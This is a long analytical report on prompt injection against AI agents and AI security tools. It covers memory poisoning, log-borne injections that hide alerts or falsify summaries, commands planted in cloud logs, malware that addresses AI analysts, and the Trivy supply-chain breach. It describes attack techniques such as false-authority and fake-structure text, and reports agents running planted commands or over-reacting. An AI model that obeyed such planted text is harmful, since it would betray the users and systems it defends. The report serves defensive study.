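A model's hijacking rate depends so heavily on the test that comparing two models across different tests is meaningless. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of similar ones, zero successful attacks would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%.

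FrontierBreach includes some of the newest models, which can be compared within this one test. Attacks succeeded in 2.4% of cases against Gemini 4 Carbon, 4.3% against Gemini 4 Argon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra (since succeeded by GPT-6.2 Astra) and 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2. The margins of error run from 2.2 to 4.2 percentage points, so the order of neighbouring models is uncertain. The spread across all the models is much larger, with Grok 4.5 at 91.4%. PromptArmor sells security services and advertises the benchmark by its high success rates against leading models, which is a reason to treat the figures as results for attacks chosen to be effective.

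Repeated attacks can hijack an agent that resists most single attempts. VentureBeat reports results from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model from February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the agent operated a graphical screen and reasoned at length before acting, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeded was 78.6%. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

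### Memory poisoning

The tests so far end with the agent's reply or last action. If the agent has a memory, one hostile message can also affect sessions that start long after the attack.

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InjecMEM*, studied an attacker who sends a single message and can't otherwise read or edit an agent's memory. Most of the message is ordinary text about a topic such as health. It is full of words that later questions on the topic are likely to contain, so the memory system is likely to retrieve it. The message also contains a short string, tuned in advance using the model's weights. When another user asks about health, the system adds the stored message to the prompt, and the string pushes the model towards an answer the attacker has chosen.

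For the attack to work, the system must retrieve the message and the model must then give the attacker's answer. On the memory system MemoryOS, the chance of both was

0.465 × 0.766 ≈ 0.356, or 35.6%

The figure was 18.1% on MemGPT, an older system, partly because the researchers reused a string tuned for MemoryOS. The message became harder to retrieve as other conversations filled the memory. MemoryOS retrieved it for 61% of first questions on the topic, but for only 35% of the first 50 questions.

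The main experiments used open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the attacker needed the weights of the target model or a closely related one. A string tuned jointly for Qwen and Mistral models had no effect on Llama. But attackers may not need to know which model they face, because a message containing three strings, one for each model, worked on all three. Simpler injections, including plain instructions, never succeeded in these tests.

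The attacker also needs a way to get hostile text into the victim's memory, which is easy if many users share one store. For a personal assistant, the text would have to arrive through something like an email that the assistant reads and saves. Tian and colleagues give an example of this route.

*From Storage to Steering* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can change an agent's behaviour with a plain-language memory entry that looks like a user preference, such as always using a certain tool. The researchers stored such an entry, cleared the conversation, and gave the agent an ordinary task. Only the memory survived from the earlier session, so any change in behaviour had to come from it. They tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each in two common software frameworks with 36 tools per framework.

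With the hostile entry in memory, the agents chose a risky tool over its safe counterpart in 97% to 100% of trials, even though the risky tool's description marked it as harmful. Entries that changed the order of steps, such as making a payment before the check that should precede it, worked in 53% to 69% of trials. With an empty memory or a harmless entry, the agents never did either. They still preferred the risky tool after more than 30 rounds, and telling them to correct their behaviour did not help, because the next task brought the entry back.

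These rates are far higher than those of Tian and colleagues, but the task was easier. The agent only had to pick one of two tools, and the memory initially held nothing else. Adding 100 harmless entries lowered the rate only slightly, to between 92% and 100%. The agents' instructions also included a sentence telling them to prioritize stored preferences, but the rate stayed at 94% or more without it.

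A more serious limitation is that agents are supposed to follow the preferences stored in their memory. The experiment shows how strongly a stored entry steers an agent, but provides less evidence of how often an outsider could plant one. When the agent stored a summary of each conversation instead of the full text, the hostile entry survived in only 61% to 64% of trials, though it worked every time it survived.

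Xu and colleagues also tried storing system rules and user preferences separately, first without and then with an instruction that the rules take priority. The table shows how often the agent still chose the risky tool.

| Framework | Protection | GPT-5 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | None | 100% | 97.2% | 100% |
| LangChain | Separate stores | 88.9% | 50.0% | 100% |
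| LangChain | Separate stores and priority rule | 8.3% | 2.8% | 63.9% |
| LlamaIndex | None | 97.2% | 100% | 100% |
| LlamaIndex | Separate stores | 94.4% | 94.4% | 100% |
| LlamaIndex | Separate stores and priority rule | 5.6% | 58.3% | 100% |

Most of the protection came from the priority rule, which works only if the model follows it. Gemini 2.5 Flash often didn't, and Claude's result depended on the framework. A rule enforced by the harness, for example by removing the risky tool from the list, would not depend on the model following it.

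### Training the model to resist

Developers can train a model on examples of injections so that it learns to ignore them. Newer models from the same developer tend to resist injections better. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their collected attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. In the Gray Swan test of Opus 5, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

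Part of such gains may come from familiarity with the attacks. Nobody had adapted the competition's attacks to Gemini 3 Pro. Gray Swan also gave the participating developers the successful attacks on their own models, which they could use to prepare later models for similar tests. Such training does not always work well. Meta designed SecAlign-70B specifically to resist injections, but it and the other open models were generally more vulnerable in the competition than the Claude and GPT models.

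There is little sign that a model must be less capable to resist hijacking. The competition's models that scored higher on difficult science questions were hijacked slightly less often, although the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often.

### Filtering what the agent reads

A filter inspects incoming text and blocks anything that looks like an injection. It also blocks some harmless material, such as a security newsletter that quotes an attack. Attackers who adapt their text to the defence have beaten many published filters.

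A filter can still be useful against attackers who make only a few attempts, but the results for Opus 4.6 suggest that it is much less useful against persistent ones. With safeguards on, more than half of the attacks on the screen-operating agent succeeded by the 200th attempt.

### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, goes further than splitting an agent into a reader and an actuator. One model receives only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. A second model, without tools, reads untrusted material and extracts the facts the plan needs. A separate program carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks actions that break a fixed policy, such as sending a private file to an address found in an email.

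CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on recognising an injection, so rewording the text doesn't help an attacker add a step to the plan. The protection moderately reduces task completion on AgentDojo, where CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantees in force and an unprotected agent completed 84%. The reduction could be larger for open-ended work, because a coding agent often can't plan its next step until it has read the files.

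In the competition's email example, a plan to find urgent messages contains no step that marks emails as read, so the advertisement could not add one. The advertisement could still influence which emails the reading model reports as urgent, so the user might miss the deadline anyway.

### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

OpenAI's March 2026 guidance, as the security vendor Penligent summarises it, is to design systems that limit the damage a successful manipulation can do. Least privilege, sandboxing and human approval all serve this purpose. Dziemian and colleagues also call for defences built into the system around the model, but their competition measured the models' own resistance and produced no success rates for such defences.

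Access control offers limited protection in these scenarios, as it usually does, because the harmful action is always close to the agent's normal job. An assistant that sorts email, for example, needs permission to mark messages as read.

A sandbox would help in one scenario, where the attacker tried to make a coding agent start another assistant with permission checks switched off, because the sandbox could restrict what both programs reach. It would not help in another scenario, where the attacker wanted the agent to add a backdoor while fixing a bug. How much a sandbox reduces the agent's usefulness depends on the job. Without network access, an agent can run tests on existing code but can't install a missing package.

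Hijacked agents often gave replies that concealed the harm, so a request for human approval should show the actual recipient, file or command, taken from the harness rather than from the agent. Most designers would require approval for a payment but not for marking an email as read, yet the attacker only needed the agent to mark an email as read to make the user miss the contract deadline.

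## Laboratory tests of AI security tools

Attackers can reach AI security tools more easily than email assistants, because security tools are designed to read records of what attackers do. To hijack an email assistant, an attacker first has to get a message into the right inbox.

### What the tools do and what they read

In a security operations centre, AI can sort alerts, summarise logs, investigate incidents and respond to them. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysts process tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which only a tiny fraction are real intrusions. At the sorting stage, the first reviewer either closes an alert or passes it on for deeper investigation, and a closed alert may never get a second look. An investigating agent then searches the logs for related events. A responding agent might block an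 internet address, disable an account or cut a computer off from the network.

Attackers can write more of these logs than the usernames in failed logins. A web server usually records the address each visitor requests and the browser description sent with the request, and the visitor can put any text in either. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) also lists the names of files in cloud storage, which the person writing or requesting a file can choose. Pandey and Bhujang point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) that a single web request can contain both an attempted break-in and text telling the AI that the request is harmless.

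Attackers could deceive machine-learning security tools before language models existed. Many antivirus products use a classifier that scores a file by features such as the system functions it calls and the text it contains. Researchers learned to improve a malicious file's score, without changing how it worked, by adding material typical of harmless software. In 2019 the security company Skylight Cyber got malware past the antivirus product Cylance by appending text from a popular video game. An attacker had to find out which features the classifier relied on, and gained only a wrong score. A plausible sentence may be enough to deceive a language model, which may also be able to run commands.

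### Errors without an attack on the AI

An AI security tool can miss an intrusion even when nobody has tried to manipulate it. Tsegai and colleagues gave agents based on GPT-4.1 a set of 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from a staged attack, and let the agents search the surrounding logs. The data contained no text planted to manipulate the AI. The researchers tested five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, and even the best one dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts.

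The agents often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong. One design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found a record. An attacker might therefore benefit from leaving few traces where an agent is likely to look.

The researchers then built a system of four agents. One plans the investigation and proposes a verdict, another runs the searches, a third challenges the verdict without seeing the planner's private reasoning, and the fourth decides. The system must investigate more completely to dismiss an alert than to pass it on to an analyst. It missed only 3.1% of attack alerts, but it sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, while the other designs sent 8.5% to 14.0%.

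That improvement may not carry over to other data, because the researchers designed the system to address failures on the same alerts. The alerts are also unusually easy to sort. Two detection rules for web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones, so a program that flagged only the alerts from those two rules would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms.

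### Hiding an alert

Pandey and Bhujang used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the analyst. For each test they generated 200 log entries, 120 of them malicious, and added hostile text to one field of each malicious entry. They used four kinds of hostile text: a direct order to ignore earlier instructions, a false claim to be a security administrator, text imitating the end of the log and a harmless verdict, and an order disguised as encoded data. They tested each kind on three tasks at four levels of protection, for a total of 48 combinations.

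The lowest level was a plain prompt. The next added labels around each field and an instruction to treat the contents as data. The other two kept the labels and added either a filter for suspicious phrases or a fixed set of permitted answers. The table gives success rates for the two attacks that worked best.

| Task | Attack | Plain prompt | Labels | Labels and filter | Labels and fixed answers |
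|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Sort | Fake structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summarise | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summarise | Fake structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Advise | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Advise | Fake structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Direct orders never made the model label a malicious entry harmless in the sorting task, and disguised orders failed at every task. Pandey and Bhujang do not report a test without planted text, but the disguised orders are a partial substitute. Since they never succeeded, the model probably made few such mistakes on its own, unless the strange text itself made it more likely to treat entries as malicious.

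Averaged over all attacks and tasks, the attack success rate fell from 26.6% with the plain prompt to 11.8% with fixed answers. But an attacker has no reason to use attacks that fail. For the two attacks in the table, the average success rate fell from about 50% to 24%.

Fixed answers also did worse than labels alone against false authority in the sorting task (33% versus 15%). Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a forced choice between two answers makes "benign" more likely in doubtful cases, though their example of the permitted answers also includes "suspicious". They did not test the filter and fixed answers together.

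A forensic agent, which examines a computer after a suspected break-in, can overlook evidence when an attacker plants instructions in the data it reads. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a talk at the Black Hat Asia security conference in 2026, Nakajima connected such an agent to Velociraptor, a tool that collects evidence from many computers. The attacker already controlled one Windows computer and created a scheduled task, which starts a program at certain times. The task's settings contained text that appeared to end the tool's output and begin a new instruction, telling the agent to report that it had found no threat.

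Nakajima tested four ways of asking the agent to check the computer, from a detailed request with a fixed answer format to a casual question, with 50 trials for each model and request.

| Request | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, fixed format | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| Concise | 10% | 44% | 34% | 100% |
| Brief | 34% | 72% | 96% | 100% |
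| Casual | 0% | 88% | 74% | 98% |

Nakajima attributes the low rates in the first row to the fixed format. But that request also listed signs of an intrusion to look for, and its sample answer had the "suspicious" field set to true. A model that tended to copy the sample answer would appear to resist the attack. Running the same request on a clean computer would show whether it also causes false alarms, but the talk doesn't include that result.

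An attacker can split hostile text across several log entries, so that a filter checking one entry at a time would find only harmless fragments. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this method, which succeeded in 76.4% of attempts. The paper's benchmark has 12,847 log entries, a fifth of them hostile, and the attacks have four goals: hiding activity, creating false alarms, extracting information and taking over the output. Without added defences, attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average across three commercial models.

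### Falsifying a summary

An analyst who reads a false summary may never open the log behind it. Pandey and Bhujang found that summaries were the easiest target. Under the plain prompt, the fake structure succeeded 96% of the time. They counted a summary as a success for the attacker if it left out the attack, accepted the planted instruction or described the activity as harmless when the log showed otherwise.

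The reported number of those summaries that explicitly labelled the entry benign is zero. This is probably too low, because the published example states that the entry "has been classified as benign". Still, many of the summaries must have misled by omission or mild wording, and a monitor that searched only for explicit verdicts of benign would miss them.

The number of log entries in the prompt can matter as much as the planted text. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* describes 2,250 runs on five small open models, in which an attacker tried to make the model's summary refer the analyst to the attacker's email address. The attack succeeded in 16.1% of all runs, and in 60.4% of those with one hostile entry among ten.

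The attack never worked when one entry among 50 or 100 was hostile. The tool first searched the logs and passed only relevant entries to the model. With 50 entries, the hostile one reached the model every time but had no effect. The search never selected it from the 100 entries, so that test didn't measure the model's resistance. Large logs are still poor protection, because an analyst who suspects something narrows the search to a few entries, which are likely to include the attacker's.

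A false report can also blame the wrong program, which could keep investigators busy while the real intrusion continues. In a demonstration, Nakajima made the forensic agent describe a legitimate browser update as malicious and invent reasons for that conclusion. The talk gives no success rate for this attack.

### Stalling the analysis

An attacker may only need to stop the AI from reaching a verdict, rather than make it reach a false one. *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster by Seymour at the hacker conference DEF CON, includes "denial of analysis" among the possible effects of hostile log text. Seymour tested a company's real log system, which few others have done, but the poster's abstract gives no success rates.

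Some defences could make stalling easier. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, placed a checking step between the logs and the AI analyst. If the check classifies an entry as an injection, the system withholds it from the analyst model and returns a standard refusal. An attacker could exploit this by putting an obvious injection in an entry that would otherwise reveal the intrusion. To prevent that, the system has to treat every blocked entry as an alert and send it to a person.

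The checks also take time. On the test machine, the median request took 14.14 seconds, compared with 0.31 seconds for an unprotected classification. At that speed, one machine handling requests one at a time would process about 6,100 a day, far fewer than the tens of thousands of alerts a large centre receives. An attacker could lengthen the queue by setting off many alerts that pass the checks. Blocked entries took only about half a second, so crude injections would not slow the system much.

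### Causing a harmful response

A security tool that can take action may itself cause the damage an attacker wants, for example by isolating healthy computers. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) simulated an intrusion that begins with a fraudulent email and ends with an attempt to steal data. The agent could read logs and emails, isolate computers, block web domains and reset accounts. Barnes ran 40 incidents with each of four models.

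The models took at least one wrong protective action in 45% to 82.5% of incidents, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the low end and GPT-5.2 at the high end. Whenever they acted, they also identified the real threat, so the problem was a lack of restraint rather than a failure of detection. GPT-5.2 typically first acted at step 4 of 15, and Sonnet 4.5 at about step 11.

We can't attribute most of these mistakes to the attacker. Every scenario contained planted text, so there is no run without it for comparison. Barnes counted an injection as successful if the agent's action used a detail, such as a domain name, that appeared only in the planted text. Planted text that fitted the incident succeeded in 15% to 25% of cases, and obvious orders in 0% to 7%. These rates are far below the rates of wrong action, so the agents probably over-react even without planted text. An attacker could exploit this by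 creating ordinary suspicious activity around a computer that the victim needs.

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested whether agents would run commands planted in cloud logs. The agents were debugging assistants, not security products, but like those products they read logs and fix problems. Shah wrote ten harmless records and 32 hostile ones, many of which presented a command as the official solution to an error. Eight models each saw every record five times. The test program intercepted the commands before they could do damage.

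| Model | Issued the planted command | Issued any dangerous command | Same, with harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

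The planted text probably influenced Sonnet 4.6, even though the model looks immune in the first column. It issued other dangerous commands in 19.4% of hostile trials and in none of the harmless ones. Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often with harmless records as with hostile ones, which suggests a general tendency to issue them.

Noticing an attack did not always prevent harm. Sonnet 4.6 detected the injection in 115 of 160 trials, and its rate of dangerous commands was 19.4%. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a command as suspicious and removed the web address that would have received stolen data, but still issued the rest of the command.

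The most effective planted text looked like an explanation of a fault rather than an order. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025), the attacker triggers errors in a web application by sending it requests. The application logs the errors together with the attacker's text, which gives a false explanation and suggests a harmful repair, such as installing an old program version with known flaws. Enough errors set off an alert, and an agent starts looking for the cause.

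Agents based on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 proposed the attacker's repair in 107 of 120 trials (89.2%). Ordinary prompt injection, delivered the same way, never worked. The agents also added correct details about the system that the attacker didn't know, which would make the false diagnosis more convincing to a human reviewer. The test favoured the attacker in one respect, because the applications had no real fault that the agents could have found instead.

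### Penetration testers attacked by their targets

Penetration testers break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. AI agents that do this work read pages from the systems they attack and have tools for running attacks. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) set up a hostile web server and sent an agent to test it. The server's page presented a command as evidence of a vulnerability. Running the command would give the server's owner control of the tester's machine.

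The researchers tried 14 versions of the attack ten times each, and 128 of the 140 attempts (91.4%) succeeded. The agent's software already labelled outside text as data, but this did not stop the attack. After they added further guardrails, all 140 attempts failed.

Mayoral-Vilches, the lead author, also led the development of CAI, the tool they tested. Rynning, who works at Oracle, discovered and reported the flaw. Developers have little reason to exaggerate the weakness of their own tool, so the first result is credible, although it covers only one tool. The second result, on the guardrails, is much weaker because the developers knew the attacks when they wrote the guardrails, and one guardrail checks for a phrase from those attacks. An attacker who rewrote the text might get through.

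Running the agent in a disposable virtual environment would give the attacker less to take over, however the prompt is worded. Dev and Nath (2026) argue in *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* that protections designed for chatbots suit these agents poorly, because such protections assume trusted input, human supervision and text-only output.

### How far the results apply to real centres

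Most of the tested models are old or small. OpenAI released gpt-4o-mini in 2024, and the five open models in *The blind sentinel* are small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Newer models may resist attacks better. Pasquini and colleagues' attack worked in 97% of trials with GPT-4o but in 82% with the newer GPT-4.1, and the two most resistant models in Shah's test were among the most recent. The exact rates are therefore weak evidence about a tool that uses a current model.

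The logs are a second weakness, because Pandey and Bhujang generated theirs with a program and Shah wrote the hostile records by hand. Real log systems shorten, reformat and discard text, which could destroy an injection before it reaches the model or, less often, make it harder to recognise. Commercial security products also add their own filters and limits, and none of these studies reports success rates for such a product.

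The tests may also understate how effective the attacks could be, because most used a fixed set of hostile texts, while a real attacker could rewrite a text that failed and try again. Investigators have already found malware containing text addressed to AI analysts, so at least some attackers are interested in this kind of attack.

### Why attackers' text has to stay in the logs

Removing everything an outsider wrote nearly solves the problem in IT operations. Pasquini and colleagues sent requests containing a unique marker to their own applications, then searched the logs for the marker to find out where outsiders' text ends up. Before an agent read the logs, a program replaced the text in those places with neutral names such as "User#12". None of the earlier attacks then worked. The agent completed 17 of 36 routine tasks with this protection and 18 without it.

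The method does so little harm there because the wording of a username rarely explains why a server has failed. But in a security investigation, the wording is often the evidence. For example, an analyst recognises an attempt to steal data from a website by the database command in the requested address. If a program replaces the address with a neutral name, the request looks like any other.

Neutral names preserve some patterns because the same text always gets the same name. An agent could still see one username failing on forty computers, but not that it belonged to an employee who left last year. A centre could have ordinary software add such facts, along with the text's length and any known attack patterns in it, and let only a person or a model without tools read the original. That would keep more of the evidence, but none of these studies tested it.

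### Filters made for logs

A checking step by Koutidis and colleagues raised the share of hostile entries detected from 25.0% to 94.5%, with one false alarm in 1,000 harmless entries. Most of the hostile entries were requests for forbidden content, taken from public collections and placed inside realistic logs. Such requests are out of place in a log, unlike a false diagnosis or a note from a supposed administrator.

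Filters did much worse against text that fit its surroundings. Microsoft's filter detected one of Shah's 32 hostile records and Google's detected none, although both detected the same text outside the logs. Of the three detectors that Pasquini and colleagues tried, two missed every false diagnosis and the third detected 15%.

Making a filter fast enough to check every alert is also difficult. Koutidis and colleagues put a smaller model in front of the full check, which cut the median delay to 0.18 seconds but lowered the detection rate to 58%.

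### Limiting answers and actions

Because filters miss so much, a security tool also needs limits on what it can do after reading hostile text. In Koutidis and colleagues' system, the model chooses from a short list of actions, such as blocking an address or stopping a program, and supplies the target. The model can't write commands itself. Ordinary software builds them after checking that the target has the right form.

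In a live test, the model proposed 41 actions. One named an invalid target, which the check would have rejected, and four would have blocked an address when the expected response was to disable a user account. Every action required human approval, and the researchers carried out none of them.

This design would stop the planted commands in Shah's test, but not an order to isolate a healthy computer, since that computer's name or address is valid. Preventing that requires a rule about the target as well as the action, such as allowing only a person to isolate a mail server. The system also limits the number of actions, which would keep one mistake from spreading across the network.

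Shah tested a simpler limit, telling the agent to report its findings without fixing anything. This reduced the rate of planted commands to 2% or less in seven of the eight models, but Llama 3.3 still issued them in 30.0% of trials. Removing the agent's tools for making changes would work for Llama too. Nakajima recommends a similar restriction for forensic agents, and notes that it stops an attacker from running programs through the agent but not from hiding evidence or creating a false lead.

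The most useful limit against hidden evidence may be a restriction on closing alerts. Pandey and Bhujang propose requiring a model to cite the log fields that support its verdict that activity is harmless. Ordinary software could then keep an alert open if all the cited fields contain text that an outsider could have written. Tsegai and colleagues built a four-agent system that already requires stronger grounds for dismissing an alert, but it accepts positive evidence of harmless activity, which an attacker could forge. They have not tested it against planted text.

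## Field reports of attacks on security tools

Since at least 2025, investigators have found malware that contains messages to AI analysts, but the published samples include no evidence that the messages fooled a security team. In March 2026, attackers replaced Trivy, a widely used security scanner, with a version that stole its users' keys. This attack was far more damaging and did not involve deceiving an AI.

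A more resistant model may help against deception, which works through the material a tool examines, but it does not help against replacement, which changes the tool itself.

### Messages to an AI analyst

macOS.Gaslight, a program that steals data from Apple computers and lets an attacker control them remotely, contains 38 fake system messages for any AI analyst that examines it. They report expired login tokens, exhausted memory, a full disk and repeated failures. Their formatting imitates the prompt that an analysis harness builds around a sample, so that the model may take them for the harness's own reports. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) concludes that the author wanted the AI to abandon the analysis, cut it short or refuse it.

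On 22 May 2026, somebody uploaded the program to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus products. In early June, Apple added the file's hash to XProtect, the malware detector in its operating system, and this update led the researchers to the sample. In late June, the VirusTotal engines that examine files without running them still didn't detect it. Conventional antivirus engines don't follow instructions in text, so their failure to detect the program doesn't show that the messages work.

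SentinelLABS does not report testing the messages on an AI analyst and does not name any victims. Its researchers attribute the program with "high confidence" to a group aligned with North Korea, mainly because Apple's detection rule places it in a family that they already associate with North Korea. They do not give the evidence for that association, so outsiders can't easily check it.

The messages contain no claim that the file is safe, so they help the attacker only if the security team treats an unfinished analysis as a clean result or never returns to it. This is fairly easy to defend against, because a harness has its own records of whether the disk is full or a token has expired. It can ignore any failure that those records don't confirm and send every unfinished analysis to a person.

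### Other samples

Check Point's *AI Evasion* describes an earlier, much cruder sample, a Windows program that an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded to VirusTotal in June 2025. Parts of the code did not work, and the program printed information that malware would normally send to its operator. It also contained a direct order to ignore all previous instructions.

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) shows that the order failed against some models. Eli Smadja, a research manager at the company, went further in a press report archived by the AI Incident Database, calling the program "naive" and saying its attack "didn't succeed". The researchers could only guess why the author included the order. The program may have been an experiment, so it is uncertain whether the author intended to attack anyone.

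Later in 2025, the security company Koi Security described a malicious package on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. The package contained a sentence assuring its reader that the code was legitimate and tested. The sentence had no function in the program, so it was probably meant for an AI scanner.

SentinelLABS mentions two other cases. Malware from a supply-chain attack called Hades begins with a fake injection. Leaked code from Shai-Hulud, malware that spread through npm, contains a "magic string" meant to stop Claude Code from analysing it. The string is probably the one Anthropic publishes so developers can test how their software handles a refusal. If so, the malware's author was using a built-in feature of the model and didn't have to manipulate it.

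The texts that did best in laboratory tests fitted their surroundings, and the fake failures in macOS.Gaslight resemble them more than the direct order of 2025 does. But five samples by different authors are too few to show that attackers in general are improving. The selection of published cases is also biased in two directions. Security companies have a commercial reason to publish novel attacks on AI, but successful attacks may go unreported, because nobody may have a reason to look at a file again after an AI analyst has dismissed it.

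### A deception attempt with a known result

In one field case with a documented outcome, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw proposed changes in February 2026 to an open-source project that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to review proposals. Sharma (2026) reports in *hackerbot-claw* that the attacker replaced the project's instruction file, which the model loads as trusted guidance. The new file contained instructions to alter a page, save the change to the project and post a false approval. After that failed, the attacker tried again with instructions that resembled an ordinary review policy.

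The model refused both times and warned the maintainers. The pipeline only let the model run commands for viewing proposals and issues and posting comments, so it could not have saved the change even if the attack had deceived it. But it could have posted the false approval, and its refusal was the only protection against that request.

### The February breach of Trivy

The same account attacked Trivy, an open-source program from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Trivy is not an AI tool, but developers of AI software use it, often as an automatic step in their build pipelines.

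The attackers got in through Trivy's pipeline, which ran on GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service. One of the automated jobs ran code from any stranger's proposed change with access to the project's secrets, so an attacker could steal a key by proposing a change, even if nobody accepted it. BoostSecurity, a company that sells pipeline security, says its scanner identified the weakness in November 2025.

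Accounts of the theft differ. According to BoostSecurity Labs' *MegaGame10418* (2026), a throwaway account proposed a change just after midnight UTC on 27 February, added code that steals secrets, and closed the proposal a minute after opening it. The attacker's collection address received its last data about nine minutes later, most likely including a powerful access token. The hackerbot-claw campaign began almost five hours after that. Sharma attributes the theft to hackerbot-claw because its code ran in Trivy's pipeline on 28 February and someone used the token 19 minutes later.

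Both accounts may have obtained the token, and a Trivy maintainer who studied the audit log believes they probably belong to the same attacker. The intruder used the token to make the project private and delete years of releases.

The evidence that an AI carried out the campaign is inconclusive. The hackerbot-claw account described itself as an autonomous agent powered by Claude Opus 4.5, and BoostSecurity Labs states that the attacker used the agent software OpenClaw. Datadog, one of the targets, writes only that the actor "claimed to be an AI agent". It counted 16 proposed changes between 27 February and 2 March. Against another project, the attacker made six attempts in 18 hours and revised the code along the way. Either an AI agent or a person with a few scripts could have done all this.

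Nobody has published records from the model. If BoostSecurity's timeline is right, the decisive theft came before the supposed agent's campaign and used a known technique, so AI may have played no part in the theft.

The intruder also targeted AI agents in February by publishing a suspicious version of Trivy's add-on for a code editor. Robert reports that the security company Socket found prompt injection in it, aimed at agents on developers' own computers. The version was available for about 34 hours.

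### How the attackers replaced the scanner

Trivy's maintainers disclosed the breach on 1 March and changed their credentials, but they did not revoke all the old ones at the same time. The change took a few days, during which an attacker with a token that still worked could have read the new secrets, according to the maintainers' advisory on GitHub, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026).

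Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) is firmer and attributes the attacker's continued access to credentials that were still valid. In *20 Days Later*, written a day after the second attack, Proulx (2026) said it was still an open question how the attacker got back in. He also withdrew his earlier claim that Aqua had never changed the stolen token, because a series of failed automatic jobs showed when it was changed. The incomplete change of credentials is the best available explanation, but the maintainers say only that it "could have" allowed the attack.

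On 19 March the attackers used their access to change the code that Trivy's users received. Developers usually request a component by a tag, which is a label such as a version number. Each tag points to one saved state of the code, called a commit, and anyone with sufficient access to the project can move it to a different commit. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags of trivy-action, which runs Trivy in GitHub's pipelines, and all seven tags of setup-trivy, which installs it. Pipelines that requested these tags then ran new code without any change by their owners.

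The attackers also published a harmful version of Trivy itself, numbered 0.69.4. The altered release process downloaded the malicious code during the build, so the code was never in the project's main source code. Reviewers of that source would have found nothing wrong, and users who built the program from it were safe.

Some early reports give 75 altered tags instead of 76. The US vulnerability database entry *CVE-2026-33634* (NVD, 2026) also gives 76, but its text closely follows the maintainers' advisory, so it is not a separate count. The security company StepSecurity, whose monitoring software runs in many public projects, provides better independent evidence. *Trivy Compromised a Second Time* (Sharma, 2026) reports that pipelines in several of these projects contacted the attackers' server, and anyone can inspect those records. The US agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited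 vulnerabilities on 26 March.

The attackers disguised the new commits by copying the author, date and description of the old ones. But the new commits lacked the originals' digital signatures, and some were dated 2021 although they built on code from March 2026.

In a pipeline, the harmful code searched the machine's memory or files for passwords and keys, encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled Aqua's. It then ran the real scan, so users saw the results they expected.

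The table shows how long the harmful versions were available, including those of LiteLLM, a later victim.

| Component | Available from (UTC) | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| trivy-action | 19 March, 17:43 | About 12 hours |
| setup-trivy | 19 March, 17:43 | About 4 hours |
| Trivy 0.69.4 | 19 March, 18:22 | About 3 hours |
| Trivy images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 | 22 March, 15:43 | About 10 hours |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 24 March, 10:39 | About 40 minutes |

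The 22 March images were packaged copies of Trivy on Docker Hub, a public registry. The attackers uploaded them with separately stolen credentials, three days after Aqua believed it had contained the attack. They also slowed the response by deleting the discussion where users were comparing evidence, then flooding its replacement with automated praise.

### From stolen keys to victims

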